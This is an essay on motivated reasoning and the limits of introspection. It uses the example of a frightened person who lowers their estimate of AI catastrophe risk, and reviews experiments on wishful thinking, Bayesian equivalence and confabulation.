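# Limits of Introspection in Detecting One's Own Motivated Reasoning About AI Risk

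## Motivated reasoning and the case of a comforting revision

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which wanting a conclusion to be true makes a person more likely to reach it. Psychologists have mostly studied it with questions about health, ability and politics, where people have obvious preferences about the answer. The debate over artificial intelligence is a newer setting. Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and people who follow the debate often put a probability on that outcome. This probability is their catastrophe estimate, and a high one can be frightening to live with.

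Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%. During a bad month, when they are sleeping poorly and thinking about little else, they read several essays arguing that people exaggerate the danger. They find the essays persuasive, lower their estimate to 15%, and feel much better. A comforting revision is a fall in the estimate that also brings relief, whatever its cause. If a reader with no stake in the answer would have moved from 40% to 27% on the same essays, then the evidence justified about half of the fall and something else produced the other twelve points.

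The person in the case has no access to the 27%. They have only introspection, which means learning about one's own mind by attending to one's thoughts and feelings. When they introspect, they find that they read some good essays and changed their mind, which is true but incomplete.

Motivated reasoning overlaps with confirmation bias, which is favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. (Psychologists also use "confirmation bias" more narrowly, for looking mainly for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis.) The two usually push the same way, since people tend to like their own opinions. But here the person's existing estimate is 40%, so confirmation bias would hold it near there while the wish for relief pulls it down.

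### How a wish gets into an argument

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of experiments and proposed that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and draw it only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The wish affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind as they look for one. For example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may build a theory about why people with their personality do well. Everything they recall may be accurate, but they don't realise that with the opposite wish they would have recalled other things and might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists.

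If Kunda is right, the person at 15% would have needed a respectable case for that number whether or not wanting a lower risk influenced their estimate, so having one tells them little about whether it did. This would also explain why they stopped at 15% instead of going to zero, since the essays could support a lot of reassurance but not that much.

In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI alignment, describes several places where the selection can happen in thinking about AI. One is the choice of framing. In a well-known 2022 analysis, Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for an AI catastrophe and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. That same year, Nate Soares listed the conditions that must all hold for things to go well,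 and estimated the chance of catastrophe at above 90%. Herd can reconcile the two framings, but only with effort. A frightened reader who comes across Carlsmith's list and finds it congenial has moved a long way toward a lower estimate before weighing any particular piece of evidence.

People also tend to choose reading that agrees with them. Herd cites a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues that found this preference with an odds ratio of 1.92, or nearly two to one. In an experiment by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, participants with strong beliefs and more knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their own side, and they used the extra time mostly to find fault, although the researchers had asked them to be objective. Memory seems to matter less. Herd found effects ranging from about 10% better recall of agreeable arguments to no difference, and sometimes better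 recall of opposing ones. Most of these studies measure a preference for what people already believe, so they show where bias can enter but don't isolate the effect of wanting something to be true.

The decision to stop thinking may be the hardest to catch, because someone who stops as soon as the answer feels comfortable can have made every step correctly. In the running case, the person read the reassuring essays, felt better, and had no particular urge to look up the replies.

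One family of explanations holds that wishes influence reasoning as a side effect of learning from reward. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a trip to lion country that ends in a mauling. Reinforcement learning makes the plan to go there less attractive, as it should, because it strengthens whatever turned out better than expected and weakens whatever turned out worse. But a visual system that learned this way would learn not to recognise lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Alexander infers that the brain keeps this kind of learning away from perception. However, people also find things out through actions, such as turning their head to look at a yellowish blob or opening a budgeting program when they suspect they are behind on their taxes, and dread can train them out of such actions. Alexander speculates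 that thinking about unfamiliar matters relies partly on brain machinery that learns from reward, and that even a small contribution from it would be enough to teach people not to check.

Herd gives a similar account. Correct answers are rewarding on average, but so are answers that a person likes for other reasons or that their peers like, and the brain mixes its predictions of these two kinds of reward. A thought that might lead to an unwelcome conclusion comes with brief discomfort, and the person's attention moves elsewhere before they have properly considered it. If this is right, introspection has little to find, because the person never formed the argument they were avoiding.

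*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, instead attributes motivated reasoning to a conflict between an old short-range planner in the brain and a newer long-range one, as when someone playing a video game at ten at night comes up with reasons why bed can wait. Steve Byrnes, in a reply to the essay, prefers the reward account but adds that anxiety holds attention on a problem involuntarily, much as an itch does, so people can't always put a threat out of mind. Fear of AI therefore gives people a motive to seek relief but also makes it hard to get relief the easiest way, by thinking about something else. A reassuring argument may then look like the best alternative. These accounts of the mechanism are theoretical, and the experiments that follow test only whether the effect exists.

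### Two sets of experiments

It is hard to tell whether someone reached a conclusion because of a wish or because of different prior beliefs, so the most useful experiments are those in which the researchers control what each participant wants. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, did this with a logic puzzle. In the standard version, a person sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7 and is told that any card with a vowel on one side must have an even number on the other. They have to pick exactly the cards that must be turned over to test the rule. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one in five people gets it right. The others tend to pick the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and to overlook the 7.

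In the first study, 44 students at Cornell filled in a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings were. Each then tested a rule about early death, using cards that stood for four people. The rule, assigned at random, was either that everyone low in emotional lability dies early or that everyone high in it does. Of the students whose own group was said to die early, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the rest. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as the claim that all women are bad drivers. Those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group succeeded 52% of the time, and the others 16%. When the stereotype about their own group was flattering, students did no better than outsiders, so familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain the gap.

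Almost the whole difference came from the neglected card, the one that could refute the rule. Dawson and colleagues suggest that when people like a claim, they in effect ask "Can I believe this?" and nearly always find some supporting evidence, but when they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an exception.

The samples are small, and a later variant had more complicated results. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used pundits' claims about the 2012 US presidential election, and its results depended jointly on ideology, which candidate the claim favoured and whether the test came before or after the vote. Still, the original result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to catch themselves reasoning badly, because the wish made people reason better. Someone who reviews their criticism of an alarming essay may find it careful and valid.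 The fault shows only in the comparison with reassuring essays, which they never criticised in the same way.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the running case, because the motive in its experiments was relief from fear. Sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock during the next few seconds. Their answer did not affect the shock, and they could earn money by being right, so it made sense to report what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time about safe patches and 68.6% of the time about dangerous ones. In three further experiments, run online, the threat was losing money, and the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8.5 percentage points. Across all four experiments,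 with 1,114 participants, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat reduced participants' accuracy above chance by almost a third.

Engelmann and colleagues had written down a model beforehand, in which a person chooses the belief that best balances comfort against cost. The amount of wishful thinking, W, comes out as

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ(s))

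Here σ is how strongly dread affects the person, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, and M is the prize for accuracy. The last term, λ(s), is how hard it is mentally to believe something other than what one saw, and it rises with the clarity of the signal, s. So wishful thinking should increase as the outcome gets worse and decrease as the prize gets larger or the signal gets clearer.

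Only the prediction about clarity held up throughout. In the shock experiment, the gap was 2.4 points for the easiest patches and about 8 for the hardest. Participants reported more anxiety when losses were bigger, but the researchers could not detect more wishful thinking. Bigger prizes did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, even where the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller, although participants took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder.

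In the fourth experiment, unlike the earlier ones, effort could improve accuracy. Participants looked at 100 dots, at their own pace, and judged whether more of them were red or blue. Only 36 people always counted the dots. They were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant wishful thinking. Larger prizes also reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is closer to an automatic process, and that clearer evidence restrains it but higher stakes alone do not. Kunda had similarly said that wanting to be accurate reduces bias only when people have a better method available and know that it is better.

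A fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared losses with gains. When participants stood to lose money, the gap was about 14 points. When the researchers presented the same outcomes as gains, the gap reversed to about 5 points in the pessimistic direction, possibly because some people were hedging. Fear of a bad outcome therefore seems to matter more than hope of a good one, and an estimate of catastrophe concerns a bad outcome.

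A tilted patch is very different from an essay about AI, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying their effect sizes to particular situations. Participants also differed in how much they engaged in wishful thinking, with a correlation of around 0.5 between the two halves of the trials, and some leaned towards pessimism. The average therefore doesn't show how far any one person leans. If I had to bet on one finding generalising, it would be the role of ambiguity.

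 The effect was larger where the evidence was unclear, and trying harder helped only where effort could make it clearer.

### Why AI risk leaves so much room

People estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have very little to count. Herd draws on a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked when expert intuition deserves trust. They concluded that the environment must have stable regularities, and that the expert needs enough practice with it and quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range geopolitical forecasting doesn't. Forecasting AI catastrophe meets them even less well, because the event that would prove a low estimate wrong is the catastrophe itself. Two people who put the risk at 15% and 40% can go for years without either being clearly corrected.

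The question also breaks up into many judgment calls. Herd's example is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave. Treating it as evidence requires estimating the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a document is if AI will go well than if it will go badly. Nobody can look this number up, and Herd calls any figure for it "a pretty wild guess", so an estimate can lean a little towards comfort and still be reasonable.

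Lowering the estimated probability of catastrophe from 40% to 27% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.8 against catastrophe. Lowering it further to 15% takes another factor of about 2.1, as if the person had also counted a nonexistent piece of evidence that would be twice as probable if AI is safe as if it isn't. Because small biases multiply, eight of about 10% each in the same direction would be enough to produce the extra factor of 2.1.

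Herd tries to quantify this compounding. He assigns a tilt to each of four stages (framing, selecting, evaluating and remembering) and a second set of tilts to the same biases in the people one listens to. For a typical thinker, the first set is 1.25, 1.9, 1.12 and 1.1, and the second is nearly identical. Multiplying all eight gives about 9, which he reduces to 6.6 because the biases won't always point the same way. The last column below applies his tilts to the running case and assumes they all favour comfort.

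| Kind of reasoner in Herd's table | Combined tilt | A warranted 50% becomes | A warranted 27% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful debiaser | 1.39 | 58% | 21% |
| Careful about selecting evidence | 2.30 | 69% | 14% |
| Typical thinker | 6.60 | 86% | 5% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97% | under 1% |

The invented person, at 15%, is close to the second row, which Herd describes as a caricature of an average scientist. On these figures, the person need not be unusually biased.

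The figures are uncertain, however, as Herd says repeatedly. The tilt for framing is a pure guess, the allowance for conflicting biases is also a guess, and the social set rests on a rough doubling. The evaluation figure comes from studies in which people rated the quality of agreeable evidence roughly 12% higher. Herd enters that as a likelihood ratio of 1.12, but a rating on a seven-point scale isn't a likelihood ratio. Half a point of undeserved credit could matter a lot for an argument that ought to double the odds and hardly at all for a weak one, and someone who reads ten essays may give that credit ten times.

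The table also mixes motivation with confirmation bias and other causes, which is probably the most serious problem for a comforting revision. Multiplying the tilts assumes that they mostly push in the same direction, but a person who starts at 40% has an existing belief that resists the fall. Herd stands by the claim that biases compound and invites readers to replace his numbers. It seems right to read the multiplication as showing how an unremarkable tilt at each stage could produce the missing twelve points, without showing that this is what happened.

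Motives can also bias people towards alarm, for instance when someone belongs to a group that expects disaster or takes pride in being willing to face it. Some people expect the worst to avoid disappointment. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, those who described themselves this way tended to show less wishful thinking.

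## What would show that a revision was motivated

A revision was at least partly motivated if the person would have changed their view less, given the same evidence, had the conclusion been unwelcome. If they would have changed it just as much, their wish for relief made no difference, however strong it was.

Whether a revision was motivated is a separate question from whether the new estimate is accurate. The person who went from 40% to 15% might be closer to the truth at 15% than at the 27% that the evidence warranted, because the essays they read could have left out good reasons for optimism. Likewise, a reader with no stake in the answer can reach a bad estimate by relying on poor essays.

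Relief doesn't settle the matter either. Anyone frightened at 40% will probably feel better at 27%, including someone whose reasoning was faultless.

To measure how much the wish for comfort contributed, the question has to compare the person with a reader who has no stake in the conclusion and would move to the 27% that the evidence warranted. A person who dreaded the conclusion would have a motive to resist it, and might have moved only to 33% on the same evidence. The gap between 33% and 15% would reveal a motive, but it would exaggerate the contribution of the wish for comfort.

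Holding the evidence fixed also leaves out any bias in how the person chose it. Fear might have led them to choose reassuring essays, which they then read fairly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that selective searching can bias beliefs even when people process what they find fairly. In the running case, the missing twelve points concern only how the person read the essays, so any bias in choosing them would be additional.

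### The case in odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 40% chance of catastrophe is odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and a 15% chance is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after = odds before / likelihood ratio against catastrophe

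Moving the odds from 0.67 to 0.18 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.8. Dividing the starting odds by the essays' likelihood ratio of 1.8 gives odds of 0.37, which is the warranted probability of 27%. Motive accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, that is about 56% of the change.

All of this assumes that someone knows what the essays were worth. The person's own two numbers, 40% and 15%, give only the total of 3.8, and several different people could end up at 15%:

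| Reader | Estimate before | Worth of the essays to this reader | Extra factor from motive | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, moderate trust in the essays | 40% | 1.8 | none | 27% |
| The person in the case | 40% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 15% |
| No stake, more trust in the essays | 40% | 3.8 | none | 15% |
| No stake, less worried beforehand | 24% | 1.8 | none | 15% |

An ordinary reader could find the essays worth 3.8. Suppose, to simplify, that the essays come from one author, who is either a good or a bad judge of AI risk. A good judge would write reassuringly with probability 90% if AI is safe and 10% if it isn't. A bad judge would do so half the time in either case. A reader who thinks there is a 36% chance that the author is a good judge should treat the essays as worth 1.8, and one who puts the chance at 73% should treat them as worth 3.8. Two people could easily disagree that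 much about a writer they had recently discovered, even if neither wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

*Reasoning about climate change* makes the same point about news that people dislike. When evidence conflicts with much of what someone knows, they can rationally conclude that the source is unreliable. If a link between people's political identity and their judgments disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, the link isn't positive evidence of political motivation, because people who only wanted to be accurate could have produced it.

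### Little's unmotivated equivalent

The political scientist Andrew Little has shown how general this problem is. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) modelled people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. He proved that, in his model, each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary reasoner who has no desire to reach a particular conclusion and starts from different prior beliefs, but who ends up with the same beliefs as the motivated person after any evidence. Little (2025) returned to the problem in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*.

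Two such people can be indistinguishable, as a simple example shows. One has a wish that always divides their odds of catastrophe by 2.1, so they say 24% when they would otherwise say 40%. They then read essays that divide their odds by 1.8, which takes them to 15%. The other has no wish, starts at 24%, and also goes to 15% after reading the same essays. Any later evidence will move both people's odds by the same factor, so watching how they respond to it can't reveal which of them has the wish.

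The result depends on what the observer knows and on how the wish works. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd summarises the 2025 version as covering studies in which researchers have only a proxy for motives, such as party membership, and don't know people's prior beliefs. The simple version above also assumes that the wish pushes equally hard whatever the evidence. This is the same as having a different prior, and Little and Nunnari call motivated reasoning of that kind "nearly impossible to detect by any design". They also consider it less harmful in the long run, since people whose motives affect only their priors will eventually converge if they see enough of the same evidence.

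The person in the running case doesn't fit the simple version, because they said 40% before reading the essays. A wish that had influenced their estimates all along would have lowered that number too, so the wish either grew stronger during the bad month or affected how they read the essays. Knowing the earlier estimate rules out the last row of the table, but not the reader who trusted the essays more. Ruling out that reader requires knowing how strong the evidence in the essays really was. Little and Nunnari say that a prior and a posterior (the belief after the evidence) are not enough without that information.

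Asking the person how much they trusted the authors would help only a little. In an earlier paper, *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models people who want to be accurate about everything but have a preferred conclusion only about a few core beliefs. To keep their beliefs coherent, they may distort others in which they have no direct stake, such as whether a nasty rumour about a close friend is true. Someone who wants AI to be safe may have no feelings about an essayist's judgment and still rate it at 73% because the essays are more comforting if the essayist is right. They would report that trust sincerely, and their arithmetic would be correct.

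In Little's model, an unmotivated reasoner can always match the motivated one. So people who defend their own revision by showing that a reasonable person could have reached 15% from these essays have also not given meaningful evidence that motive was absent.

### Experiments that separate motive from belief

Researchers can get around the problem by controlling something an ordinary observer doesn't know, most directly by assigning the motive at random. People with different priors are then split roughly equally between the groups, so a difference between the groups must come from the assignment. Dawson and colleagues did this when they told students at random which personality type dies early.

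Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski ran a similar experiment in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Misinformation Judgments* (2026). As Herd describes it, they gave participants a personality test and then told them, falsely and at random, that their personality matched some national character, which put them on "team France" or a similar team. The effects were small but highly statistically significant. Their small size is hard to interpret because loyalty to a team joined minutes ago is a weak motive compared with fear of dying. But the experiment does show that a motive can bias judgment even when participants had no earlier reason to believe one side over the other.

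Another approach is to measure priors separately. In *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024), Celniker and Ditto asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies. According to Herd, people rated the methods much lower when the results conflicted with their politics and beliefs than when they didn't know the results. Prior beliefs and preferences each had a separate effect. This addresses Little's problem, because different priors could not account for the whole gap. But experimenters can't randomly assign people's politics, so something else correlated with those politics could still explain part of what looks like preference.

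Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, defined the evidence relative to each participant's measured prior. Participants answered questions on topics such as crime, immigration and climate change by giving a number that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and had to judge whether its source was always right or always wrong. Since participants considered both directions equally likely, they should have expected either kind of source to say "higher" with 50% probability. The message therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed their trust in the source. Participants nevertheless trusted messages more when they favoured their own political side.

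This rules out an unmotivated revision that would look the same, since any reader, whatever their prior, should ignore the direction of the message. But real evidence about AI doesn't come in this form. An essay on AI safety gives reasons, which a reader can legitimately find more or less convincing.

#### Choosing between explanations

In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) studied a situation closer to reading essays, in which the same observation supports opposite conclusions depending on how one explains it. Participants saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with known mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer chose X or Y with a stated probability, chose a cart by a fair coin toss, and drew a ball from that urn. Participants saw the ball's colour and reported how likely the urn was to be X. A purple ball might point to X if it came from one cart and to Y if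 it came from the other, so the carts served as competing explanations.

Each participant went through nine such problems six times, three times with no reason to prefer either urn and three times when they would earn more if the urn was X. Since the priors and the mixtures stayed the same, any change in their answers was due to the money. Qiao classified people by how they reasoned when they had no preference. More than 60% were roughly Bayesian, meaning here that they averaged over the two carts. About 17% picked the cart that best fitted the colour they saw and reasoned as if the ball had certainly come from it. The rest hardly changed their beliefs.

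The higher payment moved the average answer towards X by only 1.7 percentage points. The shift was 0.5 points among participants who averaged and 8.4 points among those who picked a single explanation. Almost all of the average effect therefore came from the pickers, who were about one participant in six, although they made up a third of participants when Qiao allowed some groups to answer more erratically than others.

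The running case shows why picking one explanation might matter so much. Suppose the essays discuss a very detailed safety policy published by an AI company. The company may have written it because it understands the dangers and can manage them, or because its own tests were alarming. Suppose the comforting explanation implies a 15% risk of catastrophe and the alarming one 39%. Someone who gives them equal weight ends up at 27%. If a wish for relief raises the weight of the comforting explanation to 55%, they end up at about 26%, which hardly matters. Someone who picks one explanation has to end up at 15% or 39%, and when the two fit the policy almost equally well, the same small shift in weight can decide which one they pick.

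Qiao predicted that pickers would be more susceptible when the explanations fitted nearly equally well. The results were in that direction but were not statistically significant, so this part of the account remains a conjecture. The study is also new, first drafted in August 2026, and its participants wanted a payment rather than relief from fear.

Other experiments with assigned motives have produced conflicting results. According to Qiao's review of them, Mayraz found in 2011 that randomly assigned stakes moved beliefs towards the profitable outcome, and more so when people were less certain. Barron varied the payoffs in 2021 and found roughly Bayesian updating, with no significant preference for good news. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) studied beliefs that mattered to people's self-image, and found the bias strongest when participants knew how accurate their feedback was and absent when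 the accuracy was ambiguous. Engelmann and colleagues found the reverse with electric shocks and losses. Ambiguity probably lets fear influence beliefs more, but it would be unwise to assume that it strengthens motivated reasoning in general.

#### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments, where nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. They used the fact that the order of the evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. Dividing the odds by 1.8 and then by 1.2 gives the same result as dividing by 1.2 first. The order can matter if people filter out unwelcome arguments, because they can't start filtering until they know which conclusion they want, and they can't easily recover an argument they ignored.

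In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans considered six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either party's politicians endorsing it. Participants also read an argument for or against each proposition, and a random half of the time they saw the endorsements first. They rated arguments that agreed with their existing view about 10 points higher out of 100, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. People who sincerely think that their party supports better policies would also behave this way, although many earlier studies treated such results as signs of bias. Testing whether the order mattered could distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers found no effect of order.

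The second study dropped the endorsements and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the background information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. The larger difference suggests that knowing their side changed how they took in the information. It is less clear how, since the planned memory test found only a small, statistically insignificant difference. A later analysis suggested that about half of the effect of learning their side first developed while they were reading.

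Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than people believe and may arise mainly when people are arguing. This gives some reason to doubt the diagnosis in the running case, where the person was reading alone, and to suspect anyone, on either side, who reads about AI risk in order to win an argument. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, is more sceptical about the evidence on politics as a whole. He writes that scholars now mostly agree that researchers have to manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

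### Why one person cannot run the experiment

The person at 15% has only one history, in which they were frightened, read certain essays and felt better. Random assignment would need a second version of them who read the same essays with nothing to gain from believing them. They can try to imagine having wanted the opposite conclusion, but imagining a wish is different from having it, and they already know what the essays say. They also can't go back and read the essays before becoming afraid of AI.

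Qiao's experiment comes closest to studying individuals, because each participant answered both with and without a preferred outcome. But it needed 27 answers without a preference to classify how someone reasoned, and another 27 with one to see what the preference changed. Participants could repeat the task because one draw from an urn is much like another. Someone whose mind was changed by an essay about AI can't read it for the first time again, and there is no stated mixture of balls from which to calculate how strongly the essay should have affected their view.

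A person can't use other people's results to determine whether their own revision was motivated. The average effect in Qiao's experiment was 1.7 points, but almost nobody moved by close to that amount; one group moved by about half a point and another by more than eight. A frightened reader doesn't know which group they resemble, or whether the groups would look the same for a question about catastrophe.

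Experiments can still change our estimate of how likely it is that motive influenced someone in this position. Suppose half of all frightened readers let the wish for relief affect their estimate, and 60% of those readers would lower it to 15% or less after reading these essays, compared with 30% of the others. Learning that someone's estimate fell that far would then raise the probability that motive influenced them from 50% to 67%. If 50% of the others also lowered their estimates that far, the probability would rise only to about 55%. These percentages are invented, and better experiments could replace them with measured ones. But the result would still be a probability for people of this kind, and it would not show how many of this person's 25 points came from motive.

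### Motive stories for both sides

Without an experiment, people usually argue about motive by telling a story, such as that the person believed the essays because they wanted to sleep at night. People could have told an equally plausible story if the estimate had risen from 15% to 40%, since group loyalty and pride can push people towards alarm. Critics can accuse an AI company employee of protecting a salary and a researcher who studies catastrophe of protecting a grant.

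Little and Nunnari describe the same pattern in politics. When an immigrant commits a crime, people who favour more immigration accuse the media of dwelling on unusual cases and ignoring overall crime rates. People who oppose it accuse the other side of explaining away the costs of an open policy. Both sides are often equally confident that they are the ones being rational.

A plausible motive is weak evidence that a revision was motivated, because plausible motives are easy to find. If critics could supply one for 95% of motivated revisions and 90% of unmotivated ones, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. A motive also doesn't show whether the essays are good, because an argument is equally good or bad whether a frightened person or a calm one cites it.

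An argument for 15% is not suspicious merely because it is sophisticated. People sometimes treat cleverness as a sign of motive because they think intelligent people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs an unbiased Bayesian would hold. They found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias, and people who thought more analytically ended up closer to the Bayesian answer.

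Opposing motives can also act on the same person. Suppose that in the running case, the wish for relief divided the person's odds of catastrophe by 3, while loyalty to worried friends multiplied them by about 1.4. Together, the two motives would still divide the odds by about 2.1. Without either motive, the person would have said 27%. If they noticed and corrected for only the wish for relief, they would say 35%, eight points above their estimate without either motive.

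## How well people know the reasons for their own judgments

If a friend asks the person in the case why their estimate fell to 15%, they will probably name an argument, such as an essay that convinced them AI companies would notice dangerous behaviour in weak systems before building strong ones. This answer is a claim about cause. It implies that without the argument their estimate would still be near 40%, and that the wish for relief did not lower it. People often give answers like this and usually feel that they are reporting something they observed, but psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about whether they are.

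### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their most famous demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

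Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own judgments using general theories about what causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may simply know that people tend to enjoy parties for that reason, and have checked that none of their enemies was there. The answer may well be correct, but a stranger with the same theory could have given it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each reader judged the applicant in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced her. The researchers measured each detail's actual effect by comparing readers who had seen it with readers who hadn't. Other people, who never saw the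 file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

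Readers knew what had influenced their judgment of intelligence, for which most people share clear ideas about what should count. Their reports on the other three judgments were nearly useless. Their answers resembled the outsiders' on all four judgments, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories.

Most people also believe that arguments change minds, so on this account the person at 15% would name an argument whether or not it was the main reason for their 15%. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggests how that could happen. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version were much more likely to find his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made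 them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. A frightened reader might similarly find an essayist careful and fair because the essay's conclusion is comforting, and then report that the essayist's care and fairness persuaded them.

In the other study, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Readers of an essay about AI could similarly overestimate how much a vivid paragraph affected them.

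People can also blame something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had some students watch a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. Someone who has just read about motivated reasoning could similarly wrongly infer that fear changed their estimate, because fear is a plausible cause.

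### Objections, and Wilson's own doubts

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have felt silly. Nisbett and Wilson also did not rule out that people could sometimes observe their own thinking, for example if they were coached to pay attention and then interrupted mid-thought.

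Another problem with the job-applicant experiment is that it compared averages, so it couldn't show whether individuals knew what was distinctive about themselves. If one reader minded the spilled coffee much more than most people do, and knew it, the group's average would hide her accurate report.

The psychologist White made a more basic objection in 1987, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. He thought the original claim was untestable, partly because we can't assume a simple relationship between access to our mental processes and accurate reports of them. People might report a cause correctly by guessing. This matters a lot for theories of consciousness but less for the person in the case, who mainly wants to know whether their answer is right.

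*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, defends introspection on different grounds. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair of stockings without knowing why that pair seemed best. This distinction may defend introspection in the stocking case, but it doesn't help someone whose estimate is 15%. That person already knows they considered some arguments and found them convincing, and wants to know why the arguments seemed so convincing.

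In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson (2002) describes a study in which he, Patricia Laser and Julie Stone had students record their moods every day for five weeks, along with possible influences such as sleep and friendships. The students then estimated how strongly each influence was related to their mood. Their estimates were moderately accurate, but so were those of strangers who knew nothing about them and guessed for a typical student. Both groups expected sleep to matter, but it was unrelated to almost everyone's mood. The strangers agreed with each other much more than the students did, which suggests that the students drew on private knowledge and that it misled them about as often as it helped.

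Across several such studies, Wilson found that people were no better overall than strangers at explaining their own responses. But he finds this conclusion hard to accept, and says that strangers might do worse if researchers studied a broader range of responses. He also suspects that most responses have both conscious and unconscious causes, which would allow for a mixture like the one in the running case.

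Wilson thinks people feel sure of their explanations partly because they have so much inside information. The person in the case remembers the bad nights, the essays and perhaps the moment when one essay suddenly seemed to make sense, while a stranger remembers none of this. These memories make the explanation more convincing to that person, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

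People confabulate when they sincerely give a reason for a choice or belief that was not its cause. Confabulation is hard to study in healthy people because researchers rarely know the real cause. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. In a 2005 experiment, they showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, using a two-card trick, and then asked participants why they had chosen the face they now saw. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. In a follow-up, 80 people who had four seconds for each choice detected 27.5%. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

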